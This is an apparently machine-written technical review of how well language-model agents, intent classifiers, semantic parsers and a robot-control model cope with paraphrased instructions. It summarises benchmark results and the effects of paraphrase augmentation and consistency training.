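Many newer assistants use a language model in place of a separate intent classifier or semantic parser. The model reads the request along with a list of *tools*, which are functions the developer lets it use. Each tool has a name, a short description and some parameters. The model responds with a *tool call*, a line of text that names one tool and fills in its parameters. Software runs the call and returns the result, and the model then answers the user or makes another call. People usually call such a system an *agent*.

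In an example from *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a user asks "What is the capital of Brazil?" and the model can choose from three tools: `country_info.capital`, `country_info.largest_city` and `country_info.population`. The correct call is `country_info.capital(country="Brazil")`. The tool corresponds to an intent and "Brazil" to a slot value. If the user words the request differently, the model may choose another tool, fill in a different value, or answer without calling any tool. The tool descriptions are also in ordinary language, so their wording can affect the model's choice.

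### Typos and paraphrases in AgentRobustBench

Zhou and colleagues took 199 requests from five public tests of tool use and altered them in 22 ways to produce 3,522 examples. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Four of the alterations change only wording, and a language model wrote them. The table gives the average loss in accuracy for each across the 21 models.

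| What changed | Average loss (points) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in the request | 7.7 | 3.0 to 13.1 lost |
| Paraphrased request | 2.1 | 1.0 gained to 8.5 lost |
| Paraphrased tool descriptions | 0.3 | 1.5 gained to 4.5 lost |
| Paraphrased parameter descriptions | 0.7 | 1.5 gained to 5.0 lost |

The study's overall figure, a loss of under 5%, averages these four alterations and so understates the effect of typing errors. Some of that effect comes from flaws in the test. The generator was instructed to leave names unchanged, but in one request it changed a patient's name to "Jonh", and the strict scoring could penalise a model for copying the misspelling. The largest loss from paraphrasing was o4-mini's 8.5 points, but with only 199 requests the uncertainty is about nine points either way.

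The paraphrases were also mild, because the generator had to keep every place, person, number, date and other specific entity. It reworded "Find the type of gene mutation based on SNP (Single Nucleotide Polymorphism) ID rs6034464" as "Identify the kind of gene mutation associated with" the same ID, so the model still only had to copy "rs6034464" into the call. The 2.1-point loss measures the effect of rewording everything except the slot values.

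Ella Rabinovich and Ateret Anaby-Tavor (2025) reported much larger losses, of 13–19%, on one of the same five tests. According to Zhou and colleagues, they changed the set of tools as well as rephrasing requests, and many of the errors were mismatched parameter values. The losses therefore cannot be attributed to rewording alone. Strict scoring may also have inflated them, because a scoring program that expects "New York" rejects "NYC" even if the real service would accept both.

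### Losses from misleading tools and failed calls

The other 18 alterations in AgentRobustBench make the tools harder to choose or use, and some of them also add a demand to the request, such as "Please use the quickest method". Adding a second tool with the same name or a similar purpose usually lowered scores by 10 to 20 points. Runtime errors, such as a timeout after the model's first call, lowered scores by about 30 points, because many models stopped or made a wrong call instead of repeating the right one. Misleading information about tools, such as a name that suggests a cheaper or faster option, lowered scores by about 40 points.

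The last figure is probably too high. In one version of the test, the researchers added a tool called `cou_info.cap` to the Brazil example and counted only that tool as correct. A model that called `country_info.capital` scored zero, although most people would accept that choice. The two versions with abbreviated names caused the largest losses in the group.

Zhou and colleagues then adapted ToolRL, a published method that trains small models by reinforcement learning and rewards them for producing the right tool name and parameters. Their version, ToolRL-DR, replaces the training examples with about 3,900 altered ones, which cover changes in wording, extra tools and misleading information, but not runtime errors. "DR" stands for domain randomization, a robotics technique in which developers vary the training conditions widely so that real conditions are less likely to be unfamiliar. The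 table compares the two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model.

| | ToolRL | ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered examples | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Points lost to changes in wording | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Points lost to extra tools | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Points lost to misleading information | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Points lost to runtime errors | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Training on reworded requests could not help much, because the original model lost only two points when requests were reworded. The improvement on runtime errors is more surprising, since the training data contained none. After training, failures in which the model made no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 460.

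Most of the gain on examples with misleading information came from training on that same kind of alteration. In a separate experiment, training only on changed wording and extra tools raised accuracy on these examples from 18.8% to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that included misleading information raised it to 30.3%. The same rules produced the training and test alterations, so this is close to testing on rewordings from the generator that produced the training data.

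### ALFWorld-Para: 29 ways to reword an instruction

Losses are far larger when paraphrases change the names of objects. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, using ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The agent reads a description of what it can see, chooses an action such as "go to diningtable 1", reads the result, and repeats this for up to 50 steps.

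ALFWorld builds its instructions from 12 templates, such as "put a {item} in {recep}", where {recep} is a piece of furniture or a container. Developers train and test agents on the same templates, so the usual score measures success only on a narrow range of familiar wording.

The researchers used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to reword 226 instructions. They varied the object names in two ways and the rest of the sentence in nine. The table shows all eleven variations of "put a book in sidetable".

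| Part reworded | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Added words | put a hardcover book in the accent side table |
| Objects | Synonyms | put a novel in the end table |
| Action | Added words | directly put a book in the sidetable |
| Action | Synonym | set a book in the sidetable |
| Action | Two linked steps | grasp a book and put it in the sidetable |
| Action | Subordinate clause | having found a book, put it in the sidetable |
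| Action | Stated need | I want a book inside the sidetable |
| Action | Polite request | could you put a book in the sidetable? |
| Action | Request for permission | may I get a book moved into the sidetable? |
| Action | Question | is the book in the sidetable yet? |
| Action | Hint | the sidetable is currently missing a book |

Pairing each object change with each action change gives 18 combinations, bringing the total to 29 types of rewording and 6,554 instructions. Three people checked 328 of the instructions, and after the researchers settled the disagreements, 97.3% had kept the original meaning. The researchers deliberately kept some very rare synonyms, such as "cackleberry" for an egg. Rewording an instruction as a question is also debatable, since a user who asks "is the book in the sidetable yet?" may only want an answer.

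Kim and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 24 billion parameters that followed a prompt and had no training on ALFWorld. They also tested eight agents trained on its templates by reinforcement learning, one for each combination of two Qwen2.5 sizes and four training methods (PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by each of five of these 13 systems. The last three columns group the 29 types by what happened to the object names.

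| Model | Original instructions | All 29 types | Names unchanged | Words added to names | Synonyms for names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, 7 billion | 95.8 | 61.8 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 |
| StraTA, 7 billion | 92.1 | 62.5 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 15.0 |
| StraTA, 1.5 billion | 91.6 | 53.2 | 84.4 | 71.3 | 7.0 |
| Mistral Small 3, 24 billion, prompted | 80.7 | 63.8 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, prompted | 82.1 | 60.1 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 31.7 |

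Every model lost 21% to 52% of its original success rate when tasks were reworded. Synonyms caused most of the loss. GiGPO lost 34 percentage points, and synonyms account for roughly 26 of them, because it would have completed about 87% of the reworded tasks if it had done as well with synonyms as with added words. Most changes to the action had little effect, but questions and hints lowered success more.

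Training on the templates also helped with reworded instructions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 completed 29.0% of the reworded tasks with prompting alone and 61.8% after GiGPO training. But with synonyms, the gain was only about 6 points, and the trained agent lost most of its lead over larger prompted models. GiGPO's lead over the prompted Qwen3 fell from 13.7 points on the original instructions to 1.7 on the reworded ones.

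The overall scores do not predict performance with real users, because they depend on how often each type of rewording occurs in the test. In ten of the 29 types, the test replaces the names of both the item and its destination with synonyms. A user who says "put the novel on the sidetable" gives the agent at least one familiar name.

### Agents that know the synonym but leave the object

One explanation is that training on a few templates made the models forget what the synonyms mean. To check this, Kim and colleagues asked each model to match the 111 reworded names in the test with ALFWorld's 82 object types. The 7-billion-parameter models chose correctly almost 80% of the time, and training on ALFWorld had barely changed the result. Most of the names they consistently missed were unusual, such as "range eye" for a stove burner.

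The researchers then counted how often an agent picked up the right object when it was in view. With the original names, the trained agents did so in more than 90% of those steps. With synonyms, they did so in only 20–56%. Agents told to find a "novel", for example, often kept searching after seeing the book they needed.

This is partly reasonable. When the researchers tested the models' knowledge, they showed them every possible label, so a model could see that "book" was the closest to "novel". An agent in the simulation sees only the labels it has come across so far, so it cannot rule out that an unopened drawer contains an object labelled "novel".

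Training probably made the agents rely more on exact matches, because the names in the templates always match the labels in the room. But training can't be the only cause, because the prompted Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters and no such training, completed 46.4% of reworded tasks with the original names and 5.9% with synonyms.

### BINDIntent: when to settle for the closest match

Kim and colleagues' remedy, BINDIntent, leaves the agent as it is and edits the instruction while the agent works. It replaces "novel" with "book" once it is sufficiently likely that nothing better will turn up. At each step it does the following:

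1. It measures the distance between the user's word and every label seen so far. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so near-synonyms have a small distance.
2. It considers only labels within a limit, which starts at zero and rises by 0.04 per step. If "book" is 0.3 away from "novel", BINDIntent cannot choose it before step 8. This gives the agent time to find an exact match.
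3. It fits a curve, called a Weibull distribution, to the distances of the labels within the limit. From this it estimates $p_t$, the probability that an unseen object would be a worse match than the best one so far.
4. It counts the places the agent has not yet looked in, $k_t$, and computes

$$P_t = p_t^{\,k_t}.$$

$P_t$ is the probability that the best match would remain the best after the agent had looked everywhere, if each place offers one chance of a better match. With $p_t = 0.9$, $P_t$ is 35% when ten drawers are unopened and 81% when two are left. BINDIntent decides at random whether to make the replacement, so that the chance of having made it by a given step equals the highest $P_t$ so far.

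The table compares BINDIntent with two simpler methods for the GiGPO agent with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Names unchanged | Synonyms | All 29 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 89.2 | 12.1 | 61.8 |
| Always use the closest label seen so far | 62.5 | 41.9 | 54.1 |
| Ask the agent's own model at every step | 86.7 | 23.9 | 65.3 |
| BINDIntent | 88.9 | 57.6 | 77.4 |

Always using the closest label does harm because it sends the agent after the wrong object before the right one appears. Asking the model works less well than its knowledge of synonyms would suggest, and it adds 30 to 107 milliseconds to each step, depending on the model, compared with about 0.4 milliseconds for BINDIntent.

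BINDIntent still leaves a gap of about 31 points between unchanged names and synonyms. It can also slightly hurt stronger models when the names are unchanged. In that case, the three prompted models with at least 14 billion parameters lost 2.8 to 4.2 points, although their overall results improved. The researchers did not test the obvious alternative of adding synonyms to the training instructions.

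The same pattern appeared in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. Rewording lowered the scores of four trained agents by 10–20%. Their average score was 50.9 with the original instructions and 29.9 when synonyms replaced the names of objects. BINDIntent raised the scores on instructions with synonyms by only 7 to 10 points, and the overall scores by 2 to 3.

### Rewording and lost information in stronger models

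In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer and larger models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service test.

GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task's instructions. The researchers computed *prompt robustness*, the success rate on the paraphrases divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.9.

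In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, robustness to reworded prompts varied substantially between models, and the latest models were generally only modestly better than earlier ones. Most models handled tool failures and changes in data format well, so they differed more in how they handled rewording than in how they handled these technical problems. AgentRobustBench, by Zhou and colleagues, found almost the reverse. One reason may be that Rabanser and colleagues made each tool call fail with a probability of only 20%, while Zhou and colleagues made the first call fail every time.

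Chance also affects the comparison. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with identical instructions, and agents often succeeded on some runs and failed on others. If an agent completes a task 60% of the time however the user words it, two runs of that task will have different outcomes 48% of the time. Averaging over many tasks removes most of this noise. But the score is capped at 1, so lucky runs on paraphrases cannot offset unlucky ones, and a perfectly robust agent would score slightly below 1 on average.

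*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested even stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but changed the information itself and not just its wording. The changes removed details or added irrelevant or false ones in the user's request, the procedures the agent had to follow, the earlier conversation and the tool descriptions. The ten models' scores fell by an average of 21.8% on office tasks in banking, consulting and law, and by 26.4% on tasks that use everyday software. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores fell by 5.7% and 12.6%.

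On the software tasks, removing information from the user's request did the most harm. When a paraphrase drops a detail, the resulting failure can therefore be mistaken for sensitivity to wording.

Tool descriptions show especially clearly the difference between rewording and changing information. Paraphrasing them lowered the performance of the models in AgentRobustBench by 0.3 points on average. When Xu and colleagues replaced a description with a false one, the model Hunyuan-3-High completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks, though this result comes from only 19 tests. A false description causes no error message, so the agent gets no obvious sign that it is wrong. The researchers read 30 failures by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and in 27 of them the model's output never mentioned that anything might be wrong.

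### Why the figures differ

The table sets the four studies side by side.

| Study | Models tested include | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | o4-mini; open models up to 32 billion parameters | requests, with names and values kept | 2 points lost on average |
| Kim and colleagues | open models up to 24 billion parameters | instructions, often with synonyms for objects | 21–52% of successes lost |
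| Rabanser and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | instructions, reworded by GPT-4o | large differences between models |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 | information removed, added or falsified | 22% and 26% lost on average |

The losses in the first two rows differ partly because they are in different units. The 2-point loss is a difference in accuracy, while the 21–52% loss is relative to the original success rate. Measured the second way, o4-mini's 8.5-point loss on paraphrased requests is 12%.

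Most of the gap comes from changes to the object names. When the instructions in ALFWorld-Para kept the original names, the 13 prompted and trained models lost between 1 and 13 points, averaging about 6. That average, which includes the difficult questions and hints, is closer to the result in AgentRobustBench.

The agents also have different amounts of information when they choose. In AgentRobustBench, the prompt lists every available tool, so the model can compare them all and pick the closest. A household agent must choose before it has seen every option, and many assistants do something similar when they search a large catalogue or a customer's files a page at a time. Tests that list every option will miss failures that come from choosing with incomplete information.

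## Training on paraphrases and testing on unseen wording

Training on paraphrases usually improves a model's performance on other paraphrases from the same generator. Few experiments show whether the benefit extends to wording from other sources, because most use only one kind of test sentence. Liu and colleagues used three kinds in their work on RetiJev, a small model that grades eye disease from clinical notes.

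### RetiJev with and without paraphrases

A program chooses a patient's findings, such as the number of haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina, and computes the grade from published rules. The language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then writes a clinical note that reports the findings but not the grade. In a separate call, the same model extracts the findings from the note, and the researchers keep the note only if every value matches the original, so few labels should be wrong.

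DeepSeek writes each paraphrase as another note from the same findings, following two extra instructions that vary by case, such as to spell out the numbers or describe the left eye first. In a pilot experiment on three grading systems, Liu and colleagues trained one 0.8-billion-parameter model on standard notes only and another on the standard notes plus one paraphrase per case. Two larger systems with no training on the task, Qwen3.8 (27 billion parameters) and the commercial Jev 1.13, answered the same questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

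| Test notes | Trained on standard notes | Trained on standard notes and paraphrases | Qwen3.8, untrained | Jev 1.13, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard notes by DeepSeek (familiar wording) | 99.6 | 99.9 | 87.2 | 92.7 |
| Paraphrases by DeepSeek (same generator) | 83.0 | 99.5 | 84.7 | 93.1 |
| Paraphrases by Qwen3.8-Flash (unseen generator) | 78.1 | 97.4 | 83.3 | 92.0 |

For each of the two untrained systems, scores differ by less than four points between kinds of note, so the paraphrased notes are not much harder to grade. The small model's losses of 17 and 22 points must therefore come mostly from its narrow training. When trained without paraphrases, it beat both larger systems on standard notes and lost to both on every other kind.

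One paraphrase per case removed nearly all of the loss. The model still made about five times as many errors on Qwen's notes as on DeepSeek's paraphrases (2.6% against 0.5%), so some of what it learned was specific to DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues did not train a model on copied notes for comparison, but repetition probably does not explain the gain, because the model had already mastered the standard notes and more training on them would not have taught it other wordings.

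The experiment includes no wording from real users. All the patients are synthetic, and no clinician wrote any of the notes. Both generators are language models, and in the full benchmark they followed the same paraphrasing prompt. The check on the findings removes any note that a language model misreads, which probably excludes the ambiguous and careless notes that a busy doctor might write.

The full benchmark covers 11 grading systems and includes a harder set of notes from Qwen, with borderline findings, clinical shorthand and details from earlier visits. The final 0.8-billion-parameter model, which also trained on paraphrases, scored 95.9% on Qwen's ordinary paraphrases and 89.8% on the harder notes. Jev 1.13 also fell, from 83.0% to 79.4%, so harder cases probably account for part of the 0.8-billion-parameter model's drop. A 9-billion-parameter version of RetiJev with the same training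 data lost only one point, from 97.3% to 96.3%.

### CoTinyVLA: rewording a robot's commands

*CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a 0.9-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written command. Its training data contain only 40 different commands, such as "put the bowl on the plate".

The researchers made 20 rewordings of each command by changing verbs, replacing the names of objects with synonyms and varying politeness. For example, "pick up the black bowl" can become "grab the dark bowl". Almost all the rewordings (787 of 800) change the main verb or the form of the command, and 125 contain a polite phrase. During training, software replaced the original command with a random rewording 80% of the time. This added no examples, so the models trained with and without rewordings had the same amount of training.

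Lee and colleagues tested the model on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters one aspect of a task at a time. One of its seven kinds of alteration rewords the command, and the others change things such as the lighting or the robot's starting position. Because another research group built the benchmark, the reworded commands came from a generator whose wording the model had not seen in training. On tasks that involve moving a black bowl, the model completed 86.9% of the reworded tasks when it had trained on rewordings and 74.6% when it had not. Its results on the other six kinds of alteration changed by no more than 0.8 points. The 12.3-point difference has a margin of about six points either way, because the test contains only about 340 reworded tasks. Lee and colleagues also trained each version only once.

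The final model, which trained for longer, still lost accuracy on reworded commands. The table compares it with OpenVLA-OFT+, which has 7 billion parameters and had the best overall results among the larger models.

| Tasks | CoTinyVLA, original commands | CoTinyVLA, reworded commands | OpenVLA-OFT+, reworded commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (find the right bowl) | 99.4 | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| Object (put an item in a basket) | 100.0 | 89.8 | 100.0 |
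| Goal (different goals with similar objects) | 98.6 | 83.7 | 55.1 |
| Long (several steps) | 92.0 | 68.9 | 94.8 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the 23-point loss on the long tasks to the combination of many steps and changed wording. The training rewordings for these tasks may also have been less varied. A long command can name two objects and two destinations, and a rewording has to refer to all of them. On average, a long command and its rewording share 54% of their distinct words, compared with 38–44% for the other groups.

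These failures did not appear when Lee and colleagues tested the robot on paraphrases from its training set. It succeeded in all 40 runs, half of which were Goal tasks. By contrast, the robot completed only 83.7% of the benchmark's reworded commands for Goal tasks.

### Noise in requests to an assistant

*On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (Krone, Sengupta and Mansour, 2021) is an early study of this kind from Amazon. The researchers trained BERT to identify intents and slots, and altered requests from the ATIS and Snips datasets in six ways that occur in real traffic. Annotators wrote the test sentences with synonyms, abbreviations, paraphrases and changed word forms, such as "booking" for "book". The misspellings came from a collection of people's mistakes, and a program made the sixth kind of alteration by putting requests in capitals.

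The altered training sentences came from automatic methods, so most of these tests use wording from a generator that was not used for the training data. Capital letters are the exception, since the same rule produced them in both the training and test sets. The table shows intent accuracy on ATIS. Accuracy on the original sentences varies because each test uses a different selection of them.

| Change to the test sentences | Original sentences | Changed sentences | Changed sentences, after augmentation |
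|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 98.8 | 73.1 | 98.1 |
| Synonyms | 96.9 | 57.6 | 90.4 |
| Abbreviations | 96.0 | 86.5 | 88.9 |
| Paraphrases | 97.1 | 90.9 | 90.5 |
| Misspellings | 98.8 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Word forms | 98.0 | 97.1 | 95.9 |

Krone and colleagues report that augmentation improved intent accuracy on altered sentences by an average of 11.5 points across 12 comparisons. About 96% of that average gain comes from three comparisons: capital letters on both datasets and synonyms on ATIS. In the other nine, the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.4.

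Synonyms hurt performance so much on ATIS because the model relied on single words. It had linked "flight" with requests to find a flight and "plane" with questions about types of aircraft, so when an annotator wrote "planes" instead of "flights", it switched to the aircraft intent. On Snips, synonyms lowered intent accuracy by only half a point. Krone and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training sentences, since ATIS has only 430 distinct words outside its slots and Snips has 842.

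Augmenting the training data with dictionary synonyms that a language model had checked for fluency recovered 33 of the 39 points lost to the annotators' synonyms. Back-translation through Chinese recovered none of the six points lost to paraphrases. One possible reason is that synonym substitution replaces the words the model relied on, while back-translation often returns almost the same sentence. Krone and colleagues did not measure how far their back-translations differed from the originals, so this explanation is untested.

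The augmented Snips data contained 74% of the abbreviations in the test, and augmentation closed the whole gap in intent accuracy. The augmented ATIS data contained only 40%, and most of the gap remained. Annotators had used travel abbreviations such as "tix" for "tickets", which are less common in general text.

### Rewording questions for semantic parsers

In *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested three parsers on questions about geography, flights and jobs. All three designs date from 2018 or earlier, before large pretrained language models became common in parsing. The researchers altered each question in six ways. Four changed single words, one back-translated the question, and one changed its word order. For the three riskiest methods, the researchers kept an altered question only if at least two of three crowd workers agreed that its meaning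 was unchanged.

Changing whole sentences did much more harm than changing words. On GeoQuery, adding an unimportant word lowered the accuracy of the Coarse2Fine parser from 87.6% to 85.2%. Back-translation lowered it from 86.9% to 56.3%, and reordering from 90.8% to 48.9%. The reordered questions used the same vocabulary as the originals, so the parser had learned to depend on word order. Broken questions may have caused some of the failures, though. One reordered question that all three parsers got wrong begins "in s0", a leftover from the software.

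Adding altered questions to the training data improved Coarse2Fine's results on the altered test questions for all three datasets. The same six methods produced the altered questions for training and testing, so the test covered only wording from methods the model had trained on. Results improved even though nobody had checked the altered training questions. Workers had rejected 39% of the reordered test questions, so perhaps two in five of the reordered training questions had the wrong label.

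Coarse2Fine's accuracy on the original flight questions fell from 86.2% to 80.2% when it trained on all six kinds of alteration. In the other eight combinations of parser and dataset, accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that the augmentation did not harm accuracy on the original questions, but they found only that it did not significantly improve accuracy, which leaves open the possibility that it sometimes lowers it.

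### Recalling a fact through a question

A related problem arises when a language model answers questions from memory, because it learns a fact as a sentence in a document and users ask about it in a different form. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this in *Physics of Language Models* using facts about invented people, so that they could control how each fact appeared in training.

They generated biographies of 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then gives the other five facts. They trained small language models from scratch on these texts, and then on questions and answers about half the people. They tested the models with the same kinds of question about the other half, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" The models had learned the form of the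 question from other people's entries, but Anya's employer had appeared only in her biography.

| Biographies in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One per person, facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One per person, in one random order | 4.4% |
| Five per person with different wording, same order | 41% |
| One wording per person, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five per person, with different wording and random order | 96.6% |

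The model trained on one biography per person could complete the biographies almost perfectly but could not answer most questions about them. A larger model that went through the biographies 1,350 times also failed. These results separate the effect of rewording from that of extra training more clearly than most studies of intents do.

A language model learns by predicting the next word from all the words before it. If the training text always gives a person's employer after their birth date, birthplace, university and subject, the model can use that whole sequence as its cue, but a question supplies only the name. When the order and wording vary, only the name is always available as a cue, so the model learns to connect each fact directly with the name.

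Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person in the training data, a classifier identified the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could identify nearly all six facts before the first one appeared.

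When researchers reworded the biographies of only some people, accuracy also rose for people whose biographies appeared once, so not every fact needs its own paraphrases. The model apparently learned a general way of linking facts to names.

Another remedy is to mix the questions with the biographies from the start of training. With just one biography per person, this gave 86.6% accuracy on questions about people whose questions were not in the training data. But 80% of the training entries were questions, far more than in ordinary training text, and the model first learned mainly from the questions and later connected them with the biographies.

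Later studies with similar invented people support the main findings. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) used 10,000 invented people and also concluded that mixed training teaches usable knowledge, while training in separate stages encourages memorisation. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), mixed training gave about 80% accuracy on unseen questions. Models learned facts about people with more frequent biographies sooner, but final accuracy was nearly the same for everyone. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also treats sufficient variation in the text as essential for learning facts rather than memorising sentences.

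### Limits on learning from paired wordings

Rewording does not guarantee that a model will connect two versions of the same content. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) tested an extreme case by encoding the same kind of English text in up to eight separate vocabularies, so that "apple" in one had nothing in common with "apple" in another. Models with up to about a billion parameters learned each version largely separately. With eight versions, one model needed about five times as much training to predict text equally well.

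They then added passages that appeared in two versions side by side, much like a sentence and its paraphrase. The models quickly learned to translate between the versions, but this helped them learn the rest of the text only when there were eight versions rather than two. Even with eight, the largest model needed such pairs to make up half its training data. Real paraphrases share many words and should be easier to connect, but the result shows that a model can learn to match two wordings without storing their content together.

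Howe and Wingate also trained models on biographies and questions together. These models did worse than models with separate vocabularies for the two formats, which suggests that the formats competed for limited space in the network. The problem also occurs in larger models. Howe and Wingate cite a 2026 study in which leading language models could complete many facts in a passage resembling Wikipedia but could not give them in answer to a question.

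The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large Russian-language model that became sensitive to particular words after training partly on generated questions and answers. When asked how long crows sit on their eggs, it gave the number of eggs, probably because the Russian word for "how long" in that question can also mean "how many". After its developers reworded the training questions and put them in varied contexts, the error disappeared in the examples they tried.

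The rewriting method also mattered. Rewriting legal texts with a script gave no consistent improvement, so the developers left those rewrites out. Models trained on rewritten medical articles scored much higher than models trained on the originals, and the size of the gain depended on which language model did the rewriting.

### What predicts transfer to unseen wording

The table sorts several experiments by the kind of wording in the test and shows how many points accuracy changed after paraphrase augmentation. The fourth row comes from the banking experiment in which Larson and colleagues banned taboo words, and the last from the Amazon experiment that rewrote customers' messages in two styles.

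| Experiment | Familiar wording | Same generator | Unseen generator | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, pilot | +0.3 | +16.5 | +19.3 | – |
| Krone and colleagues, ATIS synonyms | +0.3 | – | +32.8 | – |
| Krone and colleagues, ATIS paraphrases | 0.0 | – | −0.4 | – |
| Larson and colleagues, taboo words | −0.3 | +14.0 | +6.5 | – |
| Lee and colleagues, Spatial tasks | – | – | +12.3 | – |
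| Amazon, customer messages in two styles | – | – | – | +2.9 |

On familiar wording, no change exceeds 0.3 points, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown the large gains or the failure of back-translation. The gain from real users' wording is the smallest outside the familiar-wording column, and repetition may explain part of it.

Augmentation can help most when the original data has little variety in wording. CoTinyVLA's robot had 40 commands, RetiJev's standard notes came from one generator, and ATIS has half as many distinct words outside its slots as Snips. In each case, a model that did very well on familiar wording lost many points on other wording. On Snips, synonyms lowered BERT's score by half a point, so augmentation could recover almost nothing. Before generating any paraphrases, a developer can measure this loss by testing the current model on a few hundred reworded requests.

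Paraphrases can help when the training data are narrow, but how they vary also matters. In the biography experiments, varying only the wording gave 41% accuracy, varying only the order gave 70%, and varying both gave 96.6%. One paraphrase per case was enough for RetiJev, probably because the rewriting instructions changed from case to case and the model could learn from all the cases together. Many paraphrases of each sentence are less useful if they all keep the same structure.

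The benefit also shrinks as the test differs more from the training paraphrases. The tests of RetiJev and CoTinyVLA were relatively close, since RetiJev's second generator was another language model and CoTinyVLA used a fixed set of rewordings of commands the robot already knew. Genie's parser did much worse on realistic commands than on new paraphrases, and training on ALFWorld's templates helped agents little when synonyms replaced the names of objects.

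A developer could estimate this distance in advance with a coverage figure like Krone and colleagues', by collecting a small sample of users' messages and counting how many of their words and phrases appear in the augmented training data. Low coverage would be a warning, as it was for abbreviations in ATIS. A system could still fail despite high coverage, because the reordered questions that Huang and colleagues' parsers failed on contained hardly any new words.

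## Training a model to answer alike across wordings

RetiJev and CoTinyVLA learned from each paraphrase as one more labelled example. This training scores each answer against its label but never compares the model's answers to two paraphrases, such as "wake me up at five am this week" and "i need to be up at five am this week". *Consistency training* adds a penalty for any difference between the two answers. The penalty needs a pair of paraphrases but no label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled requests.

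### The three terms of PPCL

Qiang and colleagues call their version Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning (PPCL). They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to write out the intent and slots of a request. For each training utterance they generated a reworded version, gave the model both, and minimised

$$L = w_1\,\ell(x) + w_2\,\ell(x') + w_3\,D(x, x').$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the model's cross-entropy loss on the original utterance $x$, and $\ell(x')$ is its loss on the reworded version $x'$. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's outputs for $x$ and $x'$, and the developer chooses the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. Setting $w_3$ to zero gives ordinary augmentation with one rewording per utterance.

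The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ are from their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$JS(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose a model choosing between "set alarm" and "create calendar entry" gives them probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for the original utterance and (0.5, 0.5) for the paraphrase. The average of the two distributions is (0.7, 0.3). Their KL divergences from this average are 0.116 and 0.087, and the mean of these is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, about 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

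If "set alarm" is correct, the cross-entropy terms are 0.11 and 0.69, so with equal weights the consistency term is only about a ninth of the total loss. The consistency term also doesn't depend on which answer is correct. It falls to zero if the model raises its second prediction to (0.9, 0.1) or if it predicts (0.7, 0.3) for both sentences. Only the cross-entropy terms push the model towards the first solution.

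Real outputs contain many words, which complicates the comparison. When a rewording only swaps words, the two outputs have the same length, and Qiang and colleagues average the divergence over the output positions. A paraphrase can change the length, so for paraphrases they average each output's probabilities over all positions and compare the two averages, which discards the order of the output words. If the model labelled the time as a date and the date as a time in the paraphrase, the two averages could still match, and the consistency term would not penalise the mistake.

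### Results for paraphrases, synonyms and sound-alikes

Qiang and colleagues tested three kinds of rewording: synonyms from a dictionary, paraphrases written by a language model trained for the purpose, and replacements that sound like the original words, to imitate speech-recognition errors. The sound-alikes do not keep the literal meaning, but the assistant should still work out what the user wanted. When "give me more lite" became "give mi moore lite", the assistant looked up the email address of a person called Mi Moore.

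Averaged over the three kinds of rewording, PPCL recovered 59% of the lost intent accuracy and 69% of the lost slot score on MASSIVE. It used 3,000 to 6,000 reworded examples of each kind. Plain augmentation with about 50,000 examples recovered 58% of the intent accuracy and 59% of the slot score.

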